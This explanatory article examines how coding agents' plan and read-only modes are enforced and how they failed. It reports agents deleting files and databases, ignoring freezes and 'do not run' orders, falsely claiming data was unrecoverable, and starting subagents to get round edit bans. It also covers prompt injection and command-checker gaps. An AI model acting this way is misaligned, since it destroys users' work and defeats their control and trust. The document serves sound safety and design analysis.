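# Plan modes and read-only modes in commercial coding agents: how they failed to prevent execution, how vendors responded, and how enforcement can be tested

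## What restricted modes promise and how they are enforced

A coding agent is a product in which a language model reads and edits code and runs commands on a user's behalf. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, the code editor Cursor, and Google's Antigravity. Each lets the user choose between modes, including restricted modes, which the vendor presents as limiting what the agent may do. The best known is plan mode, in which the agent is supposed to investigate and propose a plan without changing anything until the user approves.

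Restricted modes spread in the middle of 2025. Anthropic added plan mode to Claude Code that June, and Continue, another coding agent, had one by late July. Earlier in July, an agent on Replit, an online service for building apps, had ignored a code freeze and deleted the production database of the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Replit restored the data, and its chief executive promised a "planning/chat-only mode", as Sawers reported in *From vibe coding to vibe planning* (2025). The freeze was an instruction that the agent was still able to break, whereas a restricted mode is supposed to remove that ability.

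### One request through the agent loop

A language model by itself only writes text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out any actions that text specifies and can block them. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

The harness and the model work in a cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex CLI. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's message, its own instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to read a file, edit it or run a command. The harness performs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool calls.

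Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to failing tests. The model first issues a tool call to run the test suite. The harness passes the command to a shell, a program such as Bash that runs commands entered as text, and the output shows three failures. In the second round, the model issues calls to read two files, and in the third, to make an edit and rerun the tests. In the fourth, it writes a closing message with no tool call.

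*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls a model's reply "a request, not a decision", because the harness may run the requested call, put it to the user or refuse it. A refusal does not end the session. In Claude Code, the model receives a rejection message as the tool's result and then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed (Anthropic documents both outcomes). One restriction may therefore have to stop several attempts at the same goal, possibly by different routes. Claude Code has two paths to any file, according to guidance from the University of Vermont, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other. The built-in file tools run inside the harness's own process, while the shell starts further processes.

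### What the modes promise

Claude Code's Manual mode is a convenient baseline. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the agent can read files in the working directory freely but needs the user's consent for most file edits and for shell commands outside a built-in read-only set.

Anthropic promises that in the same product's plan mode, the agent will read, explore and write a plan without editing the user's source files. Shell commands can still run during planning, under controls that depend on the session. As of November 2026, Anthropic describes three cases. Where auto mode is available, a second model reviews most planning commands by default. Where it is unavailable, or the user has turned this review off, Claude Code asks the user before running any command outside the read-only set. In an interactive terminal session where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions,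 Claude Code does not enforce plan mode's blocks. The model is still instructed to plan without editing, but nearly any edit or command it attempts goes through without a prompt.

Ask modes are for questions about code. Cursor promises answers and exploration "without making any edits" in its *Ask mode*, and in September 2025 it listed search tools as the agent's only tools in that mode. Posit, which makes data-science software, is more explicit about its own assistant. It guarantees that *Ask Mode* will not write to the workspace or home directory or execute R or Python code, and that shell commands are limited to known read-only ones. A tester could check each part of that guarantee separately, which most vendors' wording does not allow.

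Codex has a read-only mode, which OpenAI recommends for chatting or planning without making changes. In this mode, the agent can inspect files but cannot edit them or run commands without approval, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. A user can therefore lift the limit by giving approval. To restrict Codex to reading, the mode must be combined with a policy of never asking for approval, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* sets out.

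Google presents Antigravity's Secure Mode as a way to confine the agent's commands while it keeps working. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews proposed actions in place of the user, is a borderline restricted mode. Anthropic promises fewer prompts but states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

"Read-only" means different things in different products. Cursor's Ask mode limits the agent to searching, while Claude Code's plan mode lets it run shell commands, and even a test run may leave new files on the disk.

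### Three places to put a restriction

Suppose a user in a restricted mode asks why a build fails. The model finds an old configuration file in the project folder, concludes that it is the cause, and requests a shell command that deletes it. The failure that would let the command delete the file depends on where the restriction is enforced.

An **instruction-level rule** is a restriction that exists only as text telling the model what not to do. Claude Code's plan-mode reminder is text of this kind, as are the standing instructions that users keep in a project file named CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic calls context, "not enforced configuration". If such a rule is the only protection and the model requests a forbidden action anyway, the harness runs it like any other. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that "an instruction is a preference, a permission rule is a control".

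Prompt instructions do have some effect. Before plan mode existed, the developer Wilfred Kasekende used to tell Claude Code in the prompt to make suggestions and write no code, and Sawers quotes him as saying that "generally speaking, this worked". Instructions can also express an intention, such as "leave everything as you found it", that no list of commands captures. But an instruction that the agent only generally follows is weak protection when a failure can mean a lost file.

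**A check in the harness.** Ordinary code in the harness determines whether an action can run. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Anthropic stresses that the harness enforces these rules and that instructions in a prompt do not change what it allows. An allowlist names the commands or tools that run without asking, and a denylist names those that the harness refuses. If a rule denies a whole tool, Claude Code removes that tool from the model's view, according to Anthropic. Cursor's search-only Ask mode of 2025 also relied on withholding tools.

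An agent with no shell cannot run a command that deletes a file. It also cannot run the tests or look through the project's history with the usual programs, so most plan modes keep a shell and put a command check in front of it. This check is code that reads each proposed command and either allows it, prompts the user or refuses it. The file is then deleted only if the model requests the deletion and the check lets it through. That can happen when an allowlist entry covers more than its author realized, the harness fails to apply the mode to that call, or the check misinterprets the command.

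This design carries a constant risk that the checker will misread a command. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) describes how an agent's checker parses a command's text and then passes the same text to a shell, which parses it again by its own rules. The check covers only the checker's interpretation, which may differ from the shell's. Joshi adds that a harness needs an exact interpretation of a command to approve it and a broad, suspicious one to refuse it, and that a single interpretation cannot be both.

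Anthropic is fairly open about what its checks miss. It calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile" and says that rules about particular files do not apply to a script that opens those files itself. Claude Code has an extra safeguard against deleting critical locations such as the home directory. Anthropic says this safeguard covers only two standard deletion commands and can miss some uses of them, and that other approved commands can delete the same directories. It also says the safeguard does not replace a control in the operating system.

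An **OS sandbox** uses the operating system to limit what a running process can write, read or reach. The deletion command can start, but the operating system blocks its attempt to remove the file, even if nobody understood the command beforehand. The limits also apply to any program that the command starts, so in Codex they cover version-control tools, package managers and test runners, all of which OpenAI names.

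With a sandbox the deletion needs a further failure, but the failure can be quite mundane:

- The sandbox may be off. Codex applies one by default, whereas in Claude Code the user has to turn it on, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* notes. In the May 2026 version described in Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a sandbox that could not start produced a warning, after which commands ran without it unless the user had configured a hard failure.
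- The file may lie inside the area where writing is allowed. Claude Code's sandbox leaves the working directory writable by default, so the old configuration file goes. Codex's read-only sandbox would have kept it.
- The action may take a route that the sandbox does not cover. Anthropic lists the built-in file tools and external tool servers among the things that run outside it. Bolin likewise notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to its own shell tool, and that tools from outside servers must supply their own guardrails.
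- The user may approve a second attempt outside the sandbox after the first one fails.

A sandbox does not guarantee that a product's plan mode is read-only. Most sandboxes are meant to keep an agent inside a project folder, while a plan mode is supposed to prevent the agent from changing the files in that folder.

Products combine these mechanisms very differently. In the source code that Barbaste and colleagues examined, safety layers range from only limits on cost and number of steps, in a research agent of about a hundred lines, to Codex's combination of policy rules, a reviewing model and sandboxes for three operating systems. OpenCode, an open-source agent, builds its plan mode from permission rules and a reminder to the model.

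### Where an unwanted action starts

The model may ignore or misread the rule. The agent on Lemkin's project broke the freeze without any attack, as far as the published account shows. Better training and clearer instructions reduce such failures, and a harness that blocks the call makes them harmless.

An attacker may have planted the request through prompt injection. This is text placed in material the agent reads, such as a web page, a bug report or a file in a downloaded project, to steer the agent against the user's wishes. It works because the model receives both the rule and the attack as text in its prompt. OpenAI warns Codex users that an injected agent may fetch and follow untrusted instructions, and Joshi goes further and treats everything the model produces as untrusted input to the harness. An instruction-level rule is weakest against this kind of attack because the attacker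 can write text designed to override it. A sound check or sandbox blocks a forbidden action regardless of who requested it.

The harness can also make mistakes when the model behaves well and there is no attacker. For example, the model proposes a command that looks like it only inspects files, the check approves it, and the shell writes a file. Or the user switches modes and the harness keeps applying the old rules. Joshi wrote a checklist of 30 properties for harnesses and applied it to his own harness, where 11 held, 14 did not and 5 were not tested. The failures included the rule that refusals take precedence over everything else, and the rule that no command runs without asking the user unless the harness has read it exactly as the shell will. Because Joshi assessed only his own product, the proportions are weak evidence about commercial agents, but the results show that a developer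 can state a rule precisely and still ship code that breaks it.

The causes overlap, and a user who finds a changed file can rarely tell them apart. If an agent edits source code in plan mode, the model did not follow its instruction, and the harness either had no block or had one that failed. The chat transcript shows the model's error much more readily than the missing or failed block.

### What counts as a bypass

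A bypass, as used here, is an effect that the vendor's documentation rules out for the active mode, in the version and settings the user had. Li likewise counts a violation only when a checker allows a command that does something the policy forbids when run. If a checker mistakenly approves a malformed, harmless string, that is not a bypass, because nothing happens to the user's files.

Actions that a mode permits by design fall outside the definition, even when they are unwelcome. Li reports several such modes separately from true bypasses, including a Continue setting for unattended runs that allows shell commands by default. Another example is the plan-mode session with bypass permissions available. Anthropic documents that the blocks are off in such a session, so an edit there breaks no documented promise, even if the user never read that paragraph and the screen shows "plan mode on".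 One can reasonably call that bad design, but that is a different complaint from saying that a block failed.

Actions that the user approved are not bypasses either. Approving a plan in Claude Code ends plan mode and lets the agent start editing. Users can do this by accident, because Anthropic warns that when the approval prompt is open, the key combination that normally leaves plan mode also approves the plan. A user who does this may sincerely report that the agent broke out of plan mode. However, approval covers only what the user was shown, so it is a bypass if the prompt displayed one command and the shell ran something else.

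Plan mode's promise fails if the reviewing model approves a command that then alters source code, even though each part of the procedure ran as documented. The definition counts this as a bypass because the user relied on the promise. A new cache file from the same command would not count, since plan mode never promised to leave the disk untouched.

Vendors and researchers usually disclose security flaws in released software in an advisory, a public notice that gives the affected versions, the fix and, in most cases, an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. An advisory is good evidence that a specific flaw existed, but behaviour that the vendor regards as intended seldom receives one.

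## What inspection of the software found in plan mode

The programmer Armin Ronacher examined how plan mode works in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (December 2025). The harness added a short reminder to the model's context that the agent was in read-only mode, and repeated it as the session went on. Ronacher had expected the agent's tools to become read-only, but the tools for writing files were still available. "There is no other enforcement from what I can tell", Ronacher wrote. On this account, Claude Code's plan mode was an instruction-level rule.

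The reminder was at least two months old by then, since it appears in *Claude Code System Prompt for v2.0.14 (Vanilla>Output Style)*, a copy of the prompts in a release of 10 October 2025. According to the text, the user does not want the agent to execute anything yet, so the model "MUST NOT make any edits", run tools that are not read-only, change configuration, make commits or otherwise alter the system. This rule is also meant to override every other instruction. The version Ronacher read had one exception, for the file where the model writes its plan.

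### From the reminder to the approval screen

*Plan Mode*, a chapter of an online book on Claude Code, quotes much of the code behind this workflow. The code very probably comes from the copy of Claude Code's source that became public in March 2026: one comment in it contains usage data up to 2 March, and Barbaste and colleagues date the copy they studied to that month. In that version, a planning session runs as follows:

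1. The user switches the mode on, or the model requests it with a tool call that the user has to confirm. The harness stores the current permission mode so that it can restore it later.
2. The harness inserts the reminder. The full text runs to more than 2,000 characters and sets out a workflow: understand the code, design an approach, review it, write the plan, submit it. To save money, most later reminders are a single line, and every fifth one repeats the full text.
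3. The model explores the project and writes its plan to a text file, by default in a folder outside the project. Ronacher noticed that it seems to use the ordinary editing tool for this, the same one it would use on source code.
4. When the plan is ready, the model calls a tool that ends planning. The call does not contain the plan, which the harness reads from the file.
5. The harness shows the plan to the user and asks for approval. If the user agrees, the harness restores the earlier mode and the model receives a message that it can start coding. If the user declines, planning continues.

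The approval screen in step 5 controls when the session leaves plan mode. It does not protect the files, because a model can edit source code during step 3 without leaving the mode. The screen does matter as a check on plans. According to a comment in the code, users rejected about 20% of the shortest plans and 50% of the longest.

When several Claude Code agents work as a team, members can leave plan mode without the user's approval. A member that is required to plan first sends its plan to the lead agent for approval, while one that chose to plan can leave the mode without anyone's approval.

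Anthropic could not simply remove the editing tool, because the model needed it for the plan in step 3. A proper block would have had to allow edits to the plan file and refuse all others.

### Whether the usual permission prompts still applied

Besides the reminder, Claude Code's usual permission prompts could also act as a barrier during planning, and at first they did. Ronacher, who habitually gives the agent every permission, disliked the early plan mode because it did not inherit those permissions and "asked for approval all the time". Ronacher describes this as how things were in the beginning, which suggests that later versions did inherit the user's permissions. By December 2025, a user with Ronacher's habits may therefore have had only the reminder. The article does not discuss what users with ordinary settings would have seen.

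*Claude Code's plan mode is prompt engineering, not hard enforcement*, a 2026 post by the pseudonymous eyesofish on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish articles, makes a broader claim. eyesofish evidently read the March source, since the post and the book chapter place the reminder at the same line of the same file. eyesofish found that the code for resolving permissions mentioned plan mode only twice and neither mention blocked a tool. Tools could carry a read-only label, but plan mode never checked it. According to the post, the harness therefore dispatched edits and shell commands in plan mode exactly as it did in the default mode.

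To confirm this, eyesofish switched on plan mode, told the model to forget the rule against edits and asked it to add a line to a file. The model did so immediately, which shows that no hard block stopped the edit in that session. This is poor evidence that the model disobeys, because the person who set the restriction also lifted it. A test of disobedience would need a user who wants the restriction kept. Still, plan mode is presented as a limit on the agent, and Anthropic tells users in *Choose a permission mode*, a page from September 2026, that asking in chat does not change the permission mode. In this demonstration, a chat message was enough to cancel the mode's main rule.

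The post doesn't mention a permission prompt, although one should have appeared if plan mode dispatched the edit in the same way as the default mode, which eyesofish says asks the user before unfamiliar operations. Most likely, the session had bypass permissions available. eyesofish lists bypass among the modes that the keyboard shortcut cycles through, and Anthropic states that it appears there only if the user started the session in a way that allows it. Alternatively, an earlier approval may have covered the edit, or eyesofish may have accepted a prompt and not thought it worth reporting.

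So in March 2026, plan mode probably gave a user with ordinary settings the same prompts as the default mode, plus an instruction to the model. A user with bypass available had only the instruction. The limits could be stricter for a subagent, which is an agent that the main one starts to do part of a task. Barbaste and colleagues found that when a subagent ran in the background, the harness refused any action that would otherwise have raised a prompt.

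Because of this difference, an ordinary user whose agent tried to edit a file during planning would have had a chance to refuse, even with "no enforcement" in plan mode. But the default mode, which Anthropic now calls Manual mode, gave users the same chance, and plan mode was supposed to offer more protection than that.

### Conflicting accounts of the same code

Other readers of the source have described plan mode as a hard restriction. The book chapter is inconsistent about this. Its introduction says the permission system intercepts writes, but a later passage says plan mode relies on the prompt "rather than using tool restrictions". None of the code the chapter quotes blocks an edit because plan mode is on.

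The chapter quotes a function that eyesofish seems to have overlooked. In builds with auto mode, entering plan mode could turn on the second model's review and suspend the user's riskiest allow rules, unless the session was already bypassing permissions. eyesofish had listed the code that suspends those rules among the safeguards plan mode never uses. The March source therefore had at least one protection beyond the reminder and the usual prompts, but it applied only to some sessions and did not ban edits outright.

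*Plan Mode*, a post in the series *Inside Claude Code*, claims that the harness blocks every tool without a read-only label. There are good reasons to doubt this. The post describes its code sample as simplified and names no version. It also places the plan file inside the project, whereas Ronacher and the book chapter describe a separate plans folder. The strongest reason is that the rule as printed would block the editing tool that the model uses to write its plan.

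The same post's account of a specialised planning subagent is more plausible. According to the post, the subagent lacks file-editing tools, and its prompt forbids destructive shell commands. If that is right, Claude Code restricted the subagent more firmly than the main agent, but only for edits made with those tools, not for changes made through the shell.

Anthropic has since replaced all the versions in which these findings were made. According to its later documentation, edits are blocked except where bypass permissions are available, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes version 2.1.283 in the same way. Outsiders can follow the reminder's exact wording because the software company Piebald publishes Claude Code's prompts for each release and had covered 216 versions by June 2026. However, a new block in the permission code might not appear in those prompts.

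### Removing, refusing and discouraging

Other agents have stronger designs. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes a filter that leaves the model with tools for reading files, searching code and fetching web pages, but none for editing files or running terminal commands. Even if the model tries to delete a file, it has no built-in tool for doing so. The large exception is that the filter keeps every tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for adding outside tools to an agent. If one of those tools can write to a database, the agent can presumably still use it to do so while planning.

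Barbaste and colleagues found that version 0.50.0 of Gemini CLI, Google's open-source agent, gives the model the full list of tools in plan mode but refuses calls to any that do more than read. That version dates from July 2026. This design occasionally leads to a wasted call, but a model given the list of tools it can use later may write a more realistic plan. Google's March 2026 announcement, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, also invites users to extend the mode with custom policies. The source code therefore shows only the default restrictions, which users may have loosened in a particular installation.

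OpenCode's plan mode treats edits and shell commands differently. *plan_mode* (2026), an example program written for OpenCode 1.14.20, documents that the mode's rules deny every edit outright instead of asking the user. OpenCode's *Agents* mentions an exception for plan files. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode 1.17.18 hides a tool from the model only when the rules deny it completely. The exception therefore probably keeps the editing tools visible, while the harness refuses edits to any other file. Claude Code's design called for the same kind of selective block.

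The shell is the weak point of OpenCode's plan mode. AgentScope, a framework for building agents, has an optional setting modelled on that mode. According to AgentScope's documentation, OpenCode blocks the editing tools but allows the shell for investigation, relying on the prompt to keep shell commands read-only. AgentScope calls this guarantee "softer" than its own default, because the model could still change files through the shell, and advises users to combine the setting with a sandboxed filesystem. OpenCode states only that shell commands "remain permission-controlled" in plan mode. How tightly they are controlled depends on the permission rules, and Barbaste and colleagues describe OpenCode's general defaults as permissive inside the project, with no list of dangerous commands.

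Suppose the model in OpenCode's plan mode tries to delete an old configuration file. The harness refuses if the model uses the editing tool, but if it uses a shell command, the reminder may be the only safeguard. A user who tested only the editing tool would conclude that the mode was enforced, while testing only the shell could easily lead to the opposite conclusion.

OpenCode has also changed its plan agent's restrictions, or at least its description of them. Its documentation once said that the agent's editing tools and shell were disabled. A later correction, *docs: fix plan agent docs*, said instead that the agent asks the user before using them. By version 1.14.20, the rule was to deny edits. Since the correction was labelled a fix, the old description may have been wrong while it was online, which is a good reason to check documentation against code.

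Someone who read only the code for Codex's plan setting would underestimate the protection, because the sandbox is a separate setting. Barbaste and colleagues found that the plan setting in version 0.144.1 changes the choice of model, the reasoning effort and the developer's instructions. These changes alone only discourage edits.

### How often a barrier fails

Inspection can establish whether a barrier exists in a given version, but not how often the model will request an edit that the mode forbids. The source code would be the same whether a model followed Claude Code's reminder in thousands of sessions or broke it in the first. eyesofish argues that long conversations dilute the reminder until it has no effect, but offers no measurements. The harness repeats the reminder, which should counteract some of this dilution, but only experiments can show how much.

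An inspector can find a deny rule by reading the code, even if the model never attempts an action that would trigger it. According to *plan_mode*, the model in OpenCode's plan mode reliably declines when asked to modify a file. The harness then has no edit to block, so watching the session would not show whether the deny rule was broken or missing.

Finding a rule in the software does not prove that it works, however, because a command check can misread a command. The version number also does not always identify which instructions a user's model receives. The March source of Claude Code contained an experiment with four variants of the plan-writing instructions, and a different planning workflow for Anthropic's own staff. The reminder also included a limit on how many helper agents the model could start, which depended on the user's subscription. Two people with the same release could therefore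 receive different reminders, and might see different behaviour from the same model.

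## User reports of agents acting in plan mode

Most of the evidence about what agents have done to people's projects comes from user complaints, and the best-known complaint is about a product that did not yet have a plan mode.

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database during Jason Lemkin's code freeze. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent acknowledged a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not recover the data, but the rollback worked, as Lemkin wrote in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit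 deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

On 20 July Lemkin tried another freeze and concluded that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps like Replit. Lemkin said the agent broke this freeze too, seconds later. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a planning mode and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a safeguard that does not depend on the agent following instructions.

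Other products already had a plan mode, and their users later reported similar events. The largest public record is Cursor's support forum, where most bug reports include the build the user had installed. The dates given here for those reports are build dates, so the events happened somewhat later.

### Deletions on two machines, December 2025

In *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* (2025), a Cursor user described asking Claude Opus 4.5 to deal with hung processes on a remote machine. The user wrote that the agent instead deleted files, stopped unrelated processes and wrecked a repository, and that most of this happened in plan mode. The user then had the agent write an incident report and posted it.

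The agent's report, dated 8 December 2025, begins with the harmless task of adding a dashboard display for a second machine's status. The user then asked why two test runs wrongly appeared as still in progress. The agent assumed some log directories were stale and deleted them on both machines. The repository was tracking those directories, so about 70 files showed up as deleted. The agent's repairs made things worse. It committed changes that it could not push, which left copies of the history out of sync, and it started the same test process several times.

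The user told the agent to fix everything and "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction, then stopped processes that were already running and tried to start others. It did some of this on the second machine, after the user had told it to touch only the first. The first machine recovered fully. On the second, 69 files still showed as deleted, and a test run had stopped partway through.

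A member of Cursor's staff called this "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement" before establishing which mode the session was in. The same reply asked the user to confirm that the Plan indicator had been on during the destructive commands, and to provide a screenshot and the identifiers that let engineers look up a request. The user posted none of these, and the thread closed automatically.

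It is unclear whether plan mode was on when the files were deleted. According to the agent's report, the plan-mode reminder was visible in every response, but the agent ended the report by describing the session as "Cursor IDE agent mode", which may only be a loose name for the product. The agent also linked the reminder specifically to stopping and starting processes, and never wrote that the deletions happened in plan mode. If the user turned plan mode on after the files were deleted, the deletions were not a failure of plan mode.

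The agent's and the user's accounts also differ on the original request, which was for a dashboard in one and about hung processes in the other. The report is a model's summary of a long session. The damage it lists is probably real, since the user complained of the same things. Its explanation, that eagerness to be "helpful" overrode the constraints, is much weaker evidence, because a model asked to explain its errors can produce a plausible motive whether or not it is true.

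### Edits despite the reminder

In *Another PLAN-mode disaster*, a user posted the reminder that Cursor's plan mode gave the model. It is almost word for word the Claude Code reminder that Ronacher quoted. The user had let the agent make a test change, then switched back to plan mode after the program crashed. The agent still edited a source file and rebuilt the program.

Users reported the same failure with models from three companies:

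- With Composer 1, one of Cursor's own models, a user asked for a plan and got four edited files. The screenshot in *Composer 1 agent edits files in Plan Mode* showed the edits alongside the plan-mode setting, which makes this one of the better-documented cases.
- With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the agent sometimes completed the whole job before the user had seen a plan, as a user wrote in *Plan mode allows editing files still*. Gemini 3 Flash did it too.
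- With Composer 1.5, a user asked for a change to an existing plan, and the agent changed the code, according to *Plan mode triggers code changes*. *Composer writing code in plan mode* concerns its successor, Composer 2.
- With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the agent implemented a feature during planning, as reported by Pineiro, in *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*.

The Composer 1 user added that other models had apparently inferred from their instructions that the user wanted only a plan, and had not edited the files. The Gemini user found that switching models solved the problem. If the harness had blocked every edit, the files would have stayed unchanged with any model. The differences between models suggest that Cursor relied on the reminder to prevent edits, at least in these sessions.

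In *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed (another new problem)*, the agent tried to install packages and then delete lines from a deployed file. Plan mode did not stop either attempt. The user cancelled the installation, and the deletion failed at a password prompt.

Users of Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal, made similar complaints. In *Agent Ignored PLAN Mode and Implemented Without User Approval*, armaansood reported that the agent in version 0.0.397 wrote a plan, then edited three files, committed the changes and pushed them to the shared repository without approval. A plan file from an earlier task already existed, and armaansood suggested that the agent mistook the new request for a continuation of that task. In *Plan Mode keeps executing without planning*, an Antigravity user reported that the agent, when asked for a new plan, altered the old one and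 began carrying it out. It produced a new plan only after the user deleted the old one from a cache folder. Both accounts are consistent with agents treating an existing plan as an approved one, though neither user could test this explanation.

Whether the Antigravity case is a bypass depends on whether Planning mode was supposed to block execution. In *Planning-Mode outbreak*, another user complained that the agent had twice started executing in Planning mode. Someone replied that the name was "a misnomer" for a setting that makes the agent think harder. If that is correct, the mode did not restrict execution, and the fault was a name that led users to expect it to.

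### Mode switches that the user did not make

In other reports, the session left plan mode without the user's consent. *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage* describes a user who returned to the desk to find that Cursor, on a build dated 26 November 2025, had started building an unfinished plan and had created about 50 files. The session contained a message telling the agent to implement the plan. It was formatted as a user message, but the user had not typed it.

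A staff reply in *AI implementing plans without acceptance* says the model hallucinated, or made up, a message that opens with the same words, "Implement the plan as specified". Identical wording in separate threads points more towards Cursor's own software, which may have inserted a stock message, like one a build button would send, telling the model to start work.

The December user whose agent had tried to install packages later saw the orange Plan button change to the grey Agent button without any input. In its write-up, the agent guessed that making an edit had flipped the indicator. The user thought the mode had switched off first and the edits had followed. The model kept receiving reminders that plan mode was active, so the display may not have matched the model's instructions.

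*I can't believe this bug is back again* describes the most informative case, which occurred in a build dated 9 April 2026. The agent asked a question about the scope of the work, treated the answer as confirmation of the plan, and requested a switch to agent mode. The harness returned a message that the user had rejected the switch and that the agent should not try again. The next system message stated that the agent was now in agent mode and should continue. The user stepped in before the agent changed any files.

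The model was wrong to request a mode switch, but only the harness could make the switch after the request was rejected. Cursor's staff described the problem as a race between the rejection and the mode update, which means that two parts of the program were not properly synchronized. A more obedient model would have triggered the fault less often but would not have removed it.

An agent could also keep planning after the user had told it to build. *Agent mode thinks its still in plan mode* describes a user who clicked the button to build and got dozens of long documents and no code, apparently because the model was still following its planning instructions. *Wait for Plan mode acceptance by user before continuing* reports a related fault in entering plan mode. If the user ignored the prompt offering to start planning, it timed out and the agent went ahead with the work. Plan mode's restrictions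 did not apply in that case because planning had never begun.

### Remarks taken as approval

Some of the failures follow from Cursor's own instructions. Staff told users that plan mode should not edit files until they pressed Build. But in the follow-up reminder quoted in several threads, Cursor told the model to "go ahead and do so" if the user wanted it to "begin executing the plan", so the model had to infer from the conversation whether the user had approved.

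In *Cursor started plan implementation and editing files without leaving Plan mode*, a model reviewed a plan and asked whether to add its findings. The user answered "Do it", and the agent began to write the code, although the user had not pressed the Build button. In *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing*, Baumgarten reports that another user said "let's use it" about a suggested heading, meaning that it should go into the plan, and the agent carried out the whole plan.

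A third user, who was planning changes to a deployment script, told the agent to "just put" certain commands in it. The agent edited the script and committed the result, as recorded in *PLAN mode UI button auto-switches to AGENT, chaos ensues*. The remark sounds like an order to edit, and a person could have misread it too. In all three cases, requiring a click on Build would have made clear whether the user wanted the agent to start editing.

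Copilot CLI users reported two further variants. In one, a user on version 0.0.411 asked in plan mode for an analysis of a logging problem and a list of what needed doing. The agent found a bug and fixed it in the source code. The user noticed only after the change had reached the project's main branch, possibly because the fix was correct.

In the other case, on version 0.0.416, the user used the feedback box of the plan-approval prompt to tell the agent to implement the feature. The agent did so while still in plan mode. It had been instructed to suggest leaving the mode first, so it skipped a step. But the user had explicitly asked for implementation, so it's hard to call the result unauthorised.

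### Subagents without the restriction

A subagent can make an edit that its parent agent is not allowed to make if the harness does not apply the same restriction to the subagent. The earliest account is a bug report for Claude Code 1.0.71, dated 8 August 2025 and reposted by Johnson in *Critical Bug*. The user switched on plan mode, and five minutes later the main agent started a subagent to write documentation. The subagent created a 13,491-byte document in the project folder about ten minutes before planning ended. According to the report, the fault could be reproduced every time.

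According to the same report, plan mode prevented the main agent from using the editing tools, which conflicts with what Ronacher and eyesofish found in later versions. Claude Code may have had a block in August that Anthropic later removed, or the main agent may have only followed its reminder and the user mistook this for a block. A refused edit would have settled the question, but the report does not include one.

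OpenCode's case is clearer because its plan mode has a real rule against edits. At the end of 2025, a user reported that the harness started subagents with their own default permissions, so the rule did not apply to them. In the posted transcript, the model reasons that it cannot edit in plan mode but can start a subagent that will. The user had first found the problem by accident and admitted to goading the model for the demonstration. The transcript therefore can't be used to judge how often a model would do this unprompted, but it still shows that the harness let the edit through. Someone later wrote an automated test for another OpenCode report of the same gap.

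According to AgentScope's documentation, *Plan Mode*, subagents do not automatically inherit the read-only restriction, but a future release will pass it on to them.

The problem also appeared in Cursor's Ask mode, which staff had recommended in December 2025 as the safe alternative to plan mode. By July 2026 a user had reported in *Ask mode uses a subagent to bypass restrictions of Ask mode* that the main agent started a subagent with shell access to query a local database. The user aborted it. Staff had not yet reproduced the problem, but they replied that the restriction should cover subagents and that they had seen similar reports. They also wrote that the subagent had connected to the database and run requests, which the user had not reported.

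### Cursor's replies and the search for a fix

Cursor's staff conceded early on that plan mode was not working as intended. Their explanations changed from thread to thread.

| Build date | Thread | Staff's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 13 Nov 2025 | *Composer 1 agent edits files in Plan Mode* | Apparently a bug, and a variant of a broader problem |
| 26 Nov 2025 | *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage* | The team is aware and working on it; save work often |
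| 15 Dec 2025 | *Plan mode allows editing files still* | A bug on Cursor's side with model-specific behaviour; change model or use Ask mode |
| 19 Dec 2025 | *Another PLAN-mode disaster* | Models are non-deterministic; keep chats short |
| 16 Jan 2026 | *Cursor started plan implementation and editing files without leaving Plan mode* | A known class of bugs with automatic mode switching |
| 19 Feb 2026 | *Plan mode triggers code changes* | Known, and not specific to one model; start a new chat. Later: no date for a fix |
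| 3 Mar 2026 | Baumgarten | Could not reproduce it. Later: a recent update addressed it |
| 12 Mar 2026 | Pineiro | Known; start a fresh chat. Later: a recent update fixed it |
| 25 Mar 2026 | *Composer writing code in plan mode* | Known with Composer 2; add a written rule |
| 9 Apr 2026 | *I can't believe this bug is back again* | Logged, no timeline; turn off automatic switching |

The December and February replies may both be partly right. If plan mode relied mostly on written instructions, any model could break them, and some would do so more often than others. Most of the workarounds were also written instructions. Staff suggested adding a rule file that told the model never to edit in plan mode, but the model was already not following a similar instruction. The February user tried a new chat and clearer wording, and neither helped. In *Opus 4.6 writing code in plan mode* (Panos), staff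 called the fault "still the same known issue" and asked whether the rule file had made any difference.

In early 2026, Cursor fixed at least one relevant bug, which had allowed the command-line version to use the editing tool in plan mode. The fix is listed in Cursor's release notes, *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*. The same release notes introduced agents that request mode switches on their own, with an option to approve particular switches automatically. Staff asked Baumgarten about that option. Baumgarten replied with a screenshot of the settings, and the switch happened again afterwards.

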